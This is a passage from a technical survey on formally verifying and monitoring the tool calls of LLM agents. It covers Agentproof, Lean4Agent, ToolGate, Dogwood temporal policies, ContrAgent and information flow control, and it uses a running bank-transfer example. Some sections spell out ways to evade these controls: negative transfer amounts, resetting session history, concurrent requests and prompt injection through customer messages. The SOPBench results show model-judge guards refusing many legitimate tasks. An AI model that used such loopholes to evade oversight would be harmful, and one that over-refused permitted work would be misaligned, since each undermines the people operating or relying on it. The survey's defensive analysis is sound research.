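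The checker assumes that the model may take any edge, so the checker's verdict doesn't depend on how the model decides. This can produce false alarms when the condition on an edge can never be true. The verdict is also weaker than rule C because the graph doesn't include payees, so a workflow can pass even if an employee approves Smith as the payee and the model then enters Jones in the transfer. The separate `approved` node is needed because if the automaton reacted to `ask` instead, a workflow that paid after a refusal would pass.

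### Agentproof

General-purpose model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV can perform this search, but someone has to describe the workflow in their input language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) puts the SPIN description of an eight-node email workflow at about 60 lines. The paper's own tool automatically extracts the graph from workflows written in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. LangGraph already stores nodes and edges, but the tool has to derive them from a list of tasks in CrewAI, from the order in which agents speak in AutoGen, and from nested agents in Google's kit.

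Agentproof runs six checks on the structure of the graph:

- The start leads to every exit.
- Every node that the start leads to can itself reach an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge that leaves a routing node is marked as conditional.
- The graph contains at least one human step.
- Every tool node names its tools.

The check for a human step is weak, because the bank's faulty workflow would pass it. That workflow contains `ask`, even though the shortcut bypasses that step. An optional version of the check removes all human steps and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. This version catches the mistake, because the faulty graph still leads from `route` to `transfer` after `ask` is removed.

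Developers can also write their own rules, which Agentproof compiles into automata and checks using the product search. The rule language has seven forms. A rule can forbid an event, require one event to follow another (optionally within a number of steps), require a chain of events, or require one condition to hold until another occurs. Developers can combine such rules with "and" and "or". The language can't add up amounts or measure hours, so it can't express rule B.

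The language also has no operators for the past, so it is awkward to require prior approval. Xavier and colleagues' example policy for approving software deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. By their definition of the automaton, the policy fails only if a second deployment occurs before an approval has followed the first, so an agent that deploys once without any approval satisfies it. Xavier and colleagues report that none of their 15 policies needed past operators, but this one apparently did. They acknowledge that the same team designed the language and chose the policies.

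The team also wrote the 18 workflows for the evaluation and planted known mistakes among them. Agentproof found structural defects in five workflows (28%): two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a wrongly marked router and one had a tool node that named no tools. Ten workflows (56%) had no human step. (The paper rounds these figures down to 27% and 55%.) It is less clear whether all ten needed one. The reported precision for this check is 0.75 with one false positive, which implies three clear violations and leaves six cases arguable. The results show that the tool finds planted defects, but Xavier and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates for real systems.

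The product search can catch errors that testing misses. In one workflow, it found a path that let an email draft skip human review, and ten random runs never took that path. The structural checks are also fast enough for workflows of this size. They took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes, while the 18 workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes each.

Xavier and colleagues prove that if the product search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule as its automaton defines it. This result applies to the agent only if the extracted graph matches the program. The extractors found every node and edge in 27 small test cases, but in LangGraph they identify a human step by the word "human" in its name. They would therefore classify the bank's `ask` step as a model call, and the stricter approval check would reject even the corrected workflow. A node called `human_check`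 that consults another model would count as a human step. Xavier and colleagues consider attackers who can edit workflow files, but haven't tested whether such an attacker could evade the checks.

### Contracts for steps that a model performs

A graph shows the order of steps but not what each step achieves. Programmers specify that with contracts, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. In the notation {P} F {Q}, the precondition P is what must be true of the inputs to program F, and the postcondition Q is what must be true of the result. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list isn't empty, and its postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element is larger.

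Contracts can be chained across a workflow. If each step satisfies its contract, and the precondition of each step after the first follows from the postconditions of earlier steps, then the workflow as a whole guarantees the last step's postcondition.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to workflows in which a language model performs most of the steps. Its Lean library has three layers. The first checks the graph and its variables. In one example, a step tries to merge the results of four parallel searches, but no step has passed those results out of the parallel branches. The second layer attaches preconditions and postconditions to each step and verifies that earlier steps establish every precondition. After a run, the third layer checks whether the steps in the trajectory met their postconditions.

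Since nobody can prove what the model will output, the second layer needs an assumption, which Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. For a step v and any set of established facts Π, it states:

Π ⊨ pre(v) → ∃Π′ ( Π′ = LLM(v, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post(v) )

If the facts satisfy a step's precondition, running the model on that step can produce facts that satisfy the step's postcondition. Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that current models perform well on short tasks.

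Most of the risk in an agent lies in this assumption. Suppose the bank's workflow has a step in which the model extracts the payee from a customer's message, with the postcondition that the payee appears in the bank's records. Lean can then prove that every transfer goes to a recorded payee. A customer who plants an instruction in the message makes the step fail on valid input, but the proof excludes this case by assumption. The formula also states only that a good outcome exists, which is true even of a model that fails nine times out of ten. Small failure rates also add up. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 60% of runs.

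When a workflow fails the check, the finding depends much less on LLMExec. If a step needs a file name that no earlier step has saved, even a flawless model has to guess it. Wang and colleagues note that such a workflow may still reach the right answer, but it lacks something its instructions rely on.

### What the Lean4Agent experiments measured

The experiments test whether workflows that pass the second layer also perform better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote candidate workflows and derived the conditions from their instructions. For each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues randomly drew three workflows that passed and three that failed. Five other models then ran them on 50 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified and on 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench.

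| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
| ELAIP-Bench, subset | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

The paper's headline figure of 11.94 percentage points is the average of the two differences. Each side has only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow can change the result considerably. The passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops, so the missing preconditions may not explain the whole gap.

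Some of the conditions are advice about method. Of 40 workflows for ELAIP-Bench, 21 failed the check, 13 of them only because of conditions on the graph as a whole, such as a requirement to judge all answer options in a unified way. The advice may well be good, but including it means the experiment measures the quality of the advice as well as the value of checking contracts.

The repair experiments are more convincing because they compare each workflow with a corrected version. In one software workflow, each step ran without the conversation history, although its instructions referred to earlier findings. When Wang and colleagues gave the steps access to the history, the success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. A workflow for paper questions went from 22% to 43% after repair. Both workflows were missing information, a defect the library can detect without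 data on how well the model performs the steps.

A procedure called LeanEvolve produced a separate gain of 7.47 points. It takes a workflow that passed the check but failed on a particular problem, locates the step that went wrong, has a model rewrite the workflow, and runs it again on the same problem. For the software problems, it also uses the benchmark's test results. Wang and colleagues add the newly solved problems to those already solved, so a second attempt can only raise the total, and any second attempt would probably produce some of the gain. The comparison on paper questions is fairer because it involves no test feedback. On 20 questions that had initially gone wrong, rewriting guided by the violated conditions had a solve rate about seven percentage points higher than rewriting by a model alone.

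### Contracts for tools

A developer can make a workflow less dependent on LLMExec. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), an empirical study of the contracts around model calls, ranks conditions by how strongly the program enforces them. A prompt-only condition appears only in the program's instructions to the model. With a code-checked condition, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs it if it violates the condition. The model has no means of breaking a capability-bound condition, for example because the program never offers it a certain tool. LLMExec treats prompt-only conditions as if they were dependable. If the bank adds ordinary code that looks up the extracted payee in its records, the condition on the payee becomes code-checked, and the proof no longer relies on the model to meet it.

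Tools can have contracts too. For the bank's transfer tool, with payee p and amount a, one might be:

{ balance ≥ a ∧ approved(p) } transfer(p, a) { the account pays a to p exactly once }

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent around contracts of this form. The system keeps a table of trusted facts and offers the model a tool only when those facts satisfy the tool's precondition. After the call, it tests the result against the postcondition. It updates the table only if the result passes, and otherwise discards the result.

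This guarantee covers the table but not the bank account. If the transfer tool makes a payment and then times out, the error message fails the postcondition, so ToolGate discards the message and the table records no payment. The precondition still holds, so the agent may pay again. The check also misses a double payment that the tool reports as a single one.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 45.45% of the repository-management tasks in the MCP-Universe benchmark, compared with 39.39% for the best of five other methods. ToolGate's score measures the whole system, including how it searches for and ranks tools. It doesn't show how often the contracts, which Liu and colleagues base on the tools' official documentation, describe the tools correctly.

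*VeriGuard* (2025) proves properties of a separate policy function before the agent runs. A model writes this function and the formal conditions it should meet, based on a description of the agent and a security request in plain language. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions, and the system revises the code and the conditions until the proof succeeds. At run time, the function inspects each action and can block it, end the task or have the agent plan again. For rule A, the proof could show that the function never accepts more than $5,000, whatever the input. If the model misreads the request in the same way in both the conditions and the code, the proof still succeeds.

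ToolGate checks what a tool returns, and VeriGuard proves properties of the code that guards the tool. No published work appears to prove that an agent's tool meets its contract. Methods for such a proof exist, and a bank could apply them to a transfer function whose source code it owns. If another company runs the payment service, the bank can only test the service and compare the results it reports with account statements.

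### Plans that the model writes

In some systems a model also draws up the plan. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a host agent that receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and assigns these to other agents or tools. The paper lists 16 properties for the host and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task, which passes through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". Many of the properties use a logic of branching paths, in which AG means "always, on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". For instance, AG(request → AF response) requires that every request eventually gets a response.

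Properties that seem reasonable individually can conflict. Four of the paper's properties require that every request gets a response, that the host responds only after it has started every sub-task, that a sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete, and that a sub-task in the "error" state stays there. If the balance check ends in "error" and the transfer depends on it, the transfer can never start, so the host can never respond unless it replaces the plan. A model checker would return this path as a counterexample.

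The properties also depend on the model's plan. The host has to wait for approval before making the transfer only if the plan makes the transfer depend on it. Otherwise, the host can pay immediately without violating any ordering property. Another property allows the host to call only validated agents and tools, but Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation works correctly.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, check individual plans. A model translates a plan from plain language into a Kripke structure, which consists of states, initial states, transitions between states and labels that list the facts true in each state. It also writes the goal as a formula in LTL. NuSMV then looks for a path that violates the formula φ. In the variant that the paper describes, bounded model checking, it asks a solver whether a violating path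 with k transitions exists:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(s₀, …, sₖ)

For the bank's faulty workflow and rule C, this has a solution at k = 3, which is the path that ends in the unapproved transfer. If there is no solution at a given k, longer violating paths may still exist.

On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 with NuSMV classified plans as valid or invalid with 95.89% accuracy, excluding the 6.87% of cases in which the checker reached no verdict. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, its accuracy was 99.59%, and it took about a third of the time. Formal checking could add little here because a fixed list of actions from a known starting point has only one path, so checking all paths amounts to simulating the plan. Translating the plan also adds chances for error. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's formal version passed the check without fully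 reflecting the plan. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates the model's plan for the checker PRISM and tests it against the user's rules in LTL. It reports any broken rules to both the user and the model, and the model then revises the plan.

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, also describes its method as model checking, but its main component examines recorded trajectories after the run. It provides 23 LTL rule templates. On 15 synthetic scenarios it scored 86.67%, while simple contracts on individual actions scored 80.00%. The difference is one scenario and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). The component meant to catch violations during the run scored 6.67%. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias, so it provides little evidence either way.

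### When nobody knows the graph in advance

A product search needs a finite graph before the run. Many agents have a much looser program, in which the model picks any tool, reads the result and picks again:

```
start    → model
model    → balance, ask, transfer, end
balance  → model
ask      → model
transfer → model
```

For rule C, the checker immediately returns the path start → model → transfer. The program allows this path, but the checker gives the same answer for every agent of this type, whether its model always asks for approval or never does. To pass, the program needs more structure, such as a guard that refuses `transfer` until an approval for the payee is on record. Compliance with rule C then depends only on the guard, which is a runtime monitor.

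When the agent writes a plan first, as in VeriPlan, a checker can examine the plan before the first tool call. It must check again whenever the agent changes the plan, for example after a tool fails. Some frameworks also let a program add agents or transitions during a run. Xavier and colleagues point out that Agentproof's guarantees then no longer hold unless it checks the new graph.

Even a fixed graph can allow this kind of freedom inside a node. In Lean4Agent, a single step may run its own loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the contract covers only the step's inputs and outputs. If the model in the bank's `read` step has access to the transfer tool, it can send money while reading a message, although the graph shows no transfer there. The bank can prevent this by withholding the tool from that step.

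## The theory of rules over sequences of tool calls

A guard that blocks a transfer until an approval is on record can check the calls made so far but not later ones. Well before anyone built an agent on a language model, computer scientists had worked out which rules such a program can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider considered a monitor whose only power is to stop a run. He showed that it can enforce safety properties and no others. The argument is short:

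1. Suppose a run breaks the rule. The monitor has to stop it at some point, when it has seen only a finite beginning u.
2. The monitor's decision depends only on u, so it also stops every other run that begins with u.
3. If any of those runs obeyed the rule, the monitor would be stopping a legitimate run. No continuation of u can therefore obey the rule.
4. So every violation shows in a finite beginning, which is the definition of a safety property.

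The converse holds only if the monitor can compute which beginnings are beyond repair and can prevent the event that would complete one. The bank's gateway meets both conditions for rules B and C. It stores the time and amount of each transfer in the past hour and a list of approved payees, and no transfer happens unless the gateway lets it through. The passage of time can't break rule B either, because old transfers only drop out of the total.

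A rule with a deadline, such as "every customer gets a reply within an hour", is a safety property because each violation can be detected after 60 minutes. However, a gateway cannot stop time from passing. David Basin and colleagues later refined Schneider's result by separating events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe.

"Every request is eventually answered" already fails at the third step of the argument, because a late reply always remains possible.

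In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they called edit automata. They required such a monitor to produce only runs that obey the rule, and to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. An edit automaton can hold actions until the whole sequence is acceptable, then release them together. Suppose the bank moves money between its own accounts with two calls, a debit and a credit, and the rule is that every debit has a matching credit. A monitor that can only stop the run does not help, because stopping after the debit leaves it unmatched. An edit automaton holds the debit until the agent requests the credit.

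On finite runs, this method can enforce any rule that a program can check, as long as doing nothing obeys the rule. On endless runs, it can enforce a rule if a run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's beginnings do. The rule "every request gets its own reply" does not meet this condition. In a busy support service, at least one request may be waiting for a reply at every moment, so no beginning obeys the rule even if every request eventually gets its reply.

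The method also assumes that the agent keeps issuing actions while the monitor withholds them. An agent usually waits for the result of each action, so if it needs the debit's confirmation number to request the credit, the agent and the monitor wait for each other forever.

Refusal is enough to enforce the bank's rules, but editing is still useful. If the agent proposes a transfer to an unapproved payee, the gateway itself can ask the employee and release the transfer after a yes. For rule B, it can hold a second $3,000 transfer until the first is more than an hour old. It could also cut the second transfer to $2,000, but this would leave an invoice partly unpaid. Inserting a standard acknowledgement to each customer can even satisfy "every request is eventually answered", although the formula doesn't cover whether the acknowledgement answers the customer's question.

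### Rules B and C in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents' actions, in August 2026. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. As in Cedar, the engine denies by default, and a forbid rule overrides a permit. To the ordinary `when` condition, which reads the current request, Dogwood adds a temporal condition, written `when temporal`, which reads the record of earlier events.

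InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists four operators for common cases:

- `formerly` tests whether an event occurred within a time window, such as an approval of this payee in the past day.
- `count_within` counts events, such as the transfers in the past five minutes.
- `count_distinct_within` counts different values, such as the number of payees the agent has paid today.
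- `sum_within` adds up a quantity, such as the amounts transferred in the past hour.

All four are abbreviations for expressions in a smaller core language, a subset of MFOTL. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's hosted platform for agents, AWS writes sums out in the core language. Rule B, adapted from its example of a cumulative budget, becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
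when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 1h (
        Action::"transfer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: amt
        } && tp(t)))) == total
    && total > 5000
};
```

The inner part finds every transfer requested in the past hour, with its amount `amt` and its position `t` in the record. Including the position ensures that two transfers of the same amount are counted separately. The `sum` expression adds the amounts, and the rule forbids the call if the total exceeds $5,000. The total includes the current request, so a second $3,000 transfer within the hour brings it to $6,000 and the engine denies the call.

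The engine records a `request` event for each call it authorizes, a response event when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. An authorized transfer therefore counts toward the hourly allowance even if it fails, while a denied transfer doesn't.

This detail creates a loophole in the bank's policy. Rule A permits any amount up to 5,000, including −5,000. If the agent requests a transfer of −$5,000, the engine authorizes and records it, and the total stays at −5,000 even if the transfer tool rejects the call. The agent can then transfer $10,000 within the hour. Adding the condition `context.input.amount > 0` to rule A prevents this.

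Rule C has to go into the same permit, because a separate permit for approved payees would restrict nothing as long as the old permit for rule A remained. The combined rule is:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"payments",
  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"approve"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
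    output.approved: true
  }
}
when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

The temporal condition checks for an approval with the same payee as the current transfer and the answer "yes". It follows an AWS example that permits a sale of shares only after approval of the same stock and number of shares. AgentCore limits each window to 24 hours, so approvals lapse after a day, whereas the original formula for rule C let them last for the whole run. AgentCore's `count` doesn't distinguish between people, so it can't require approval from two different employees.

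Cedar itself still makes the final decision. Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in the request's context, and its interpreter fills in the field from the event history before Cedar evaluates the request. For rule B, Cedar in effect evaluates the following, with an invented name for the field:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.hourlyTotalExceeded };
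```

Dogwood automates the earlier workaround in which the host attaches the past hour's total to the request. The theorem that a forbid rule overrides every permit still covers Cedar's model of this last step, but not the interpreter that checks whether the total exceeds the limit.

In principle, the interpreter needn't reread the whole record for every call. "Once φ" holds now if φ holds now or "once φ" held at the previous event. "φ since ψ" holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held at the previous event. For formulas without data, a monitor therefore needs to store only one bit per subformula. For formulas with data, it must store more. Rule C requires a table of approved payees, and rule B requires every transfer of the past hour, because each transfer leaves the window at a different moment. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length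 of the log.

### Three transfers at once

Rule B sums requests. A developer might prefer to sum responses, since these represent money that has moved. The pending transfer has no response yet, so the developer adds its amount to the total. This version works if the agent attempts three transfers of $2,000 one after another. The totals are $2,000, then $4,000, then $6,000, and the engine denies the third transfer.

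AWS's announcement of Dogwood considers what happens when all three requests arrive before any transfer has settled:

| Request | Settled responses plus this request | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | 0 + 2,000 | Allow | 2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | 0 + 2,000 | Allow | 4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | 0 + 2,000 | Allow | 6,000 | Deny |

With a $5,000 limit, the rule that sums responses allows $6,000, while the rule that sums requests stops at $4,000. Tests that wait for each call to finish before starting the next would not show this difference. Summing requests works only if the engine records each authorized request before it decides the next one.

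Summing requests also has a drawback. If a $3,000 transfer fails because the payment service is down, the agent can't retry it for an hour.

Rule C has to match a response, not a request, because an employee who has received a question has not yet answered it. The stricter version of rule C, which requires a fresh approval for each transfer, is harder to get right. AWS's example of a one-time approval permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. Two transfers sent at the same moment both pass this test, since neither has completed when the engine checks the other. If the rule matched transfer requests instead, it would deny every transfer, because the pending request would itself count as a transfer since the approval. The bank could compare the number of transfers requested, including the pending one, with the number of approvals.

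### When part of the history is missing

A temporal rule is only as reliable as the record used to check it. In AgentCore, the record covers one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Starting a new session gives the caller an empty record and resets the hourly total to zero. AWS warns that such limits therefore don't constrain a determined caller. The bank can also reset the total by accident, because adding or changing a temporal policy ends all open sessions.

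Rule C is safe when the record is empty, because the engine finds no approval and denies the transfer. In general, losing history makes a rule stricter if it requires an earlier event and more lenient if it limits earlier events. To keep rule B from becoming more lenient, the bank would have to generate the session identifiers itself or keep the total in the payment service.

The record also has to cover every tool that can cause the effect. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from AWS that sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints with one shared event history. A rule can therefore block outbound web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But if a developer gives the agent direct access to a file, the history doesn't record reads of that file. Marc Brooker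 of AWS concedes that the design has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

AWS says its open-source interpreter for Dogwood is for testing the language, not for production. According to InfoQ, an operator would have to add features including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separation between customers' histories.

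### Why history makes a policy harder to analyse

Policies with temporal conditions lose Cedar's automated analysis, which is AWS's stated reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

The engine decides a call by evaluating a formula on a single finite history, which it can always do for rules like those above. An analyst comparing two policies must determine whether they disagree on at least one history, and histories can have any length.

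For LTL without variables, an algorithm can always decide whether some sequence, however long, satisfies a formula, although the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Formulas with variables for data values are harder to handle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every question in first-order logic, even without temporal operators. First-order logic does have a complete proof system, so a systematic search eventually finds a proof of any valid formula. First-order temporal logic has no such system, even when restricted to finite runs.

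In 2000, Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev identified an important family of restricted forms that remain decidable. Its main restriction is that any part of a formula beginning with a temporal operator may refer to at most one unspecified object. Rule C meets this restriction because "once approved(p)" involves only the payee p, but AWS's rule for selling shares doesn't, because "once approved this stock in this quantity" involves both a stock and a quantity.

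Counting causes its own difficulty. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with just two counters can simulate any computation if it can add one, subtract one and test for zero. A policy with enough access to history can force an agent to act out such a program:

1. Each line of the program becomes a tool, and some of these tools stand for "add one to counter 1" or "subtract one from counter 1".
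2. The policy permits a tool only if the previous call was to the line that comes before it in the program.
3. Where the program tests whether counter 1 is zero, the policy tests whether the record contains equally many additions and subtractions.
4. The last line becomes a tool called `halt`.

Some permitted sequence of calls reaches `halt` exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they stop. So no tool can decide every question about policies that compare counts over an unlimited history. It may still be possible to analyse a smaller language or a particular policy. Rule B, for example, is simple enough for a person to reason about on paper.

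An analyst can recover some answers by treating each temporal field as an unknown that may be true or false. If the solver then finds no way for a supervisor to transfer more than $5,000 in one call, the result holds for every history. But this method discards the relationships between fields. Suppose the bank shortens the window in rule B from an hour to half an hour. If all amounts are positive, the half-hour total can never exceed the hourly total, so the new policy is strictly more permissive. The solver treats the two fields as unrelated, so it would include the impossible case in which only the half-hour total is too high and report the policies as incomparable.

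An analyst can also use bounded model checking, which leaves histories longer than the bound unchecked, or a proof by induction, as in *Tether*. The proof needs a suitable intermediate claim about the history.

AWS has since moved towards analysing such rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service in preview that flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside an agent's approved access. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Greenlight searches combinations of possible tool calls and returns a counterexample if a combination breaks a rule. AWS says that finding no counterexample amounts to a mathematical proof, but only for the policies and system the customer has modelled.

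Greenlight can deploy its policies to Strands Box, which runs Dogwood, so the analysis may well cover some temporal conditions. Neither article says whether the search covers histories of every length. If it stops at a fixed number of calls, Greenlight has eased but not removed the trade-off between expressing history in a policy and analysing that policy.

### Contracts between the agent and its environment

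*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* accepts a less expressive language in return for some automatic analysis. Its system, ContrAgent, comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Sponsio Labs. It writes rules as assume-guarantee contracts, an established method for designing systems from separate components. A contract has two parts:

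- The assumption A states what the environment must do. It may refer to tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents.
- The guarantee G states what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds.

A run satisfies the contract if it satisfies A → G. For rule C, the assumption A could be that every recorded approval comes from an employee, and the guarantee G could be that the agent pays only approved payees. If a forged approval leads to a payment, the assumption failed but the agent did not break the contract, so the bank knows to repair the approval service and not the agent.

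ContrAgent translates each assumption and guarantee into a finite automaton, like the one that checked rule C on the bank's workflow. It keeps counters outside the automaton and passes in only whether a comparison such as "at most five transfers" is currently true. During a run, the contract's value is "idle" once the assumption can no longer hold, "fail" if the guarantee can no longer hold but the assumption still can, and "active" otherwise.

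This also lets ContrAgent handle the rule "every request is eventually answered". The contract stays active while a reply is pending. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending replies, and the contract fails if the agent still doesn't send them. ContrAgent therefore detects the violation but relies on the model to prevent it. When a call would break a safety rule, however, ContrAgent can block the call, redirect it to a safer alternative or refer it to a person.

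Before any of this happens, ContrAgent checks the contracts against each other. For contracts 1 to n, it asks whether some run satisfies

(A₁ ∧ G₁) ∧ … ∧ (Aₙ ∧ Gₙ)

If no such run exists, ContrAgent looks for the smallest groups of clauses that can't all hold at once. Suppose one contract requires the agent to forward every complaint to the complaints desk, and another forbids forwarding once a customer has sent an account number. A customer can send a complaint with an account number, so both assumptions can hold while the guarantees contradict each other. ContrAgent then reports a conflict. If one contract applied only to business customers and the other only to private ones, their assumptions could never both hold, and there would be no conflict.

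This test can miss conflicts. Suppose one contract requires the agent's next action after a transfer to be a receipt, and another requires it to be a ledger entry. A run without transfers satisfies both, so the formula above has a solution even though the agent can never make a transfer and obey both contracts. The analysis also loses information about counters. It includes the fact that "at most five" excludes "more than seven", but not that a count rises only when a call occurs, so it could accept a requirement for three transfers alongside a ban on all transfers.

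### How the contracts performed

SOPBench tests whether agents follow written operating procedures in seven areas of customer service, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permissible under the procedure, and "success" is the share of these that the agent completes. "Safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that are correctly blocked. The ContrAgent researchers ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

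| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The two methods that rely on a model's judgement also achieved high safety, but did so by refusing many legitimate tasks. The difference grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, success fell to 18% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at or above 77% with ContrAgent. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but remained at 98% with ContrAgent.

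ContrAgent performed well on SOPBench partly because the benchmark supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints, which the researchers used to build the contracts. The results show that a formal checker can enforce a clearly structured procedure with little disruption to legitimate work.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate tasks. However, it identified legitimate recipients using the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a real deployment wouldn't have. Another version reduced the share to 1.7%, but the researchers had derived its contracts from the same attacks. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's written answer, which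 a gateway for tool calls can't prevent.

Contracts can also be used to grade finished runs. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, an agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. Researchers applied 37 procedural rules to 4,464 recorded runs. Depending on the area, Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it never completed all four attempts at a task without breaking a rule. Much of this is due to one rule in the policies, which forbids an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97–99% of its passing runs. This result is therefore weak evidence of dangerous behaviour, but it shows that an agent can reach the correct final state while breaking rules along the way.

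## Proofs about where data may flow

Rule D forbids the bank's agent from paying an account whose number comes from untrusted text. To enforce it, a system has to track where the agent got the account number in the call. Information flow control does this by labelling data and computing a new label whenever a program copies or combines it.

### Labels and how they combine

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across requests, distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit who may receive data, from integrity labels, which limit what the data may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest scheme, in which data is either public (L) or secret (H), and either trusted (T) or untrusted (U).

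The labels have an order, written ⊑. L ⊑ H means that public data may go wherever secret data may go, and T ⊑ U means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both:

L ⊔ H = H  and  T ⊔ U = U

A letter that quotes one secret figure is therefore secret, and payment details taken partly from an untrusted email are untrusted. A set of labels with this kind of order and a join for every pair is called a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also needs a greatest lower bound for every pair, but information flow control can do without it.)

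A label can also be a set of permitted readers. If Smith, Jones and the bank may read one statement, and Jones, the bank and an auditor may read another, then only Jones and the bank may read a summary of both. The join in this lattice is the intersection of the two sets.

Before each tool call, a policy compares labels with limits. It can set a limit for each argument and another for the decision to make the call. The decision's label depends on everything the model has read by then. For rule D, the bank requires the payee's label to be T.

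### What noninterference claims

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the strongest property of this kind, noninterference, in 1982. Imagine running a system twice with the same public data but different secrets. Under noninterference, an outsider who sees only the public results can't tell the two runs apart. If d₁ =_L d₂ means that two sets of stored data agree on everything public, the property is:

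d₁ =_L d₂ → run(d₁) =_L run(d₂)

For integrity, the two runs differ only in their untrusted data, and every trusted result must be the same in both. At the bank, this would mean that changing the text of a customer's message could never change which account receives money.

Noninterference compares two runs, so no single run can violate it. It is therefore not a safety property, and *Tether* points out that a monitor that watches one run can't enforce it precisely. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

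Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Suppose the bank's agent reads Smith's balance and, if it exceeds $100,000, asks a mailing company to send him an investment brochure. The request contains no figure from the account, but the mailing company can infer that Smith is rich. Noninterference rules this out. Explicit secrecy allows it, because it only requires that the steps the agent actually took don't copy secret data to a public place. If g is the combined effect of those steps on the stored data, the condition is:

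d₁ =_L d₂ → g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

### Rule D when the agent reads messages

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models, because a model may paraphrase untrusted text, summarize it, or use it to choose a later tool call. The cautious solution is to give everything the model outputs the join of the labels on all the text it has read so far.

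For the bank's agent, this works as follows:

1. The agent starts with the bank's instructions and an employee's request, so its context has the label T.
2. It reads a customer's message, which has the label U. The context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
3. It requests a transfer. The payee and the decision to pay both have the label U, so the policy denies the call.

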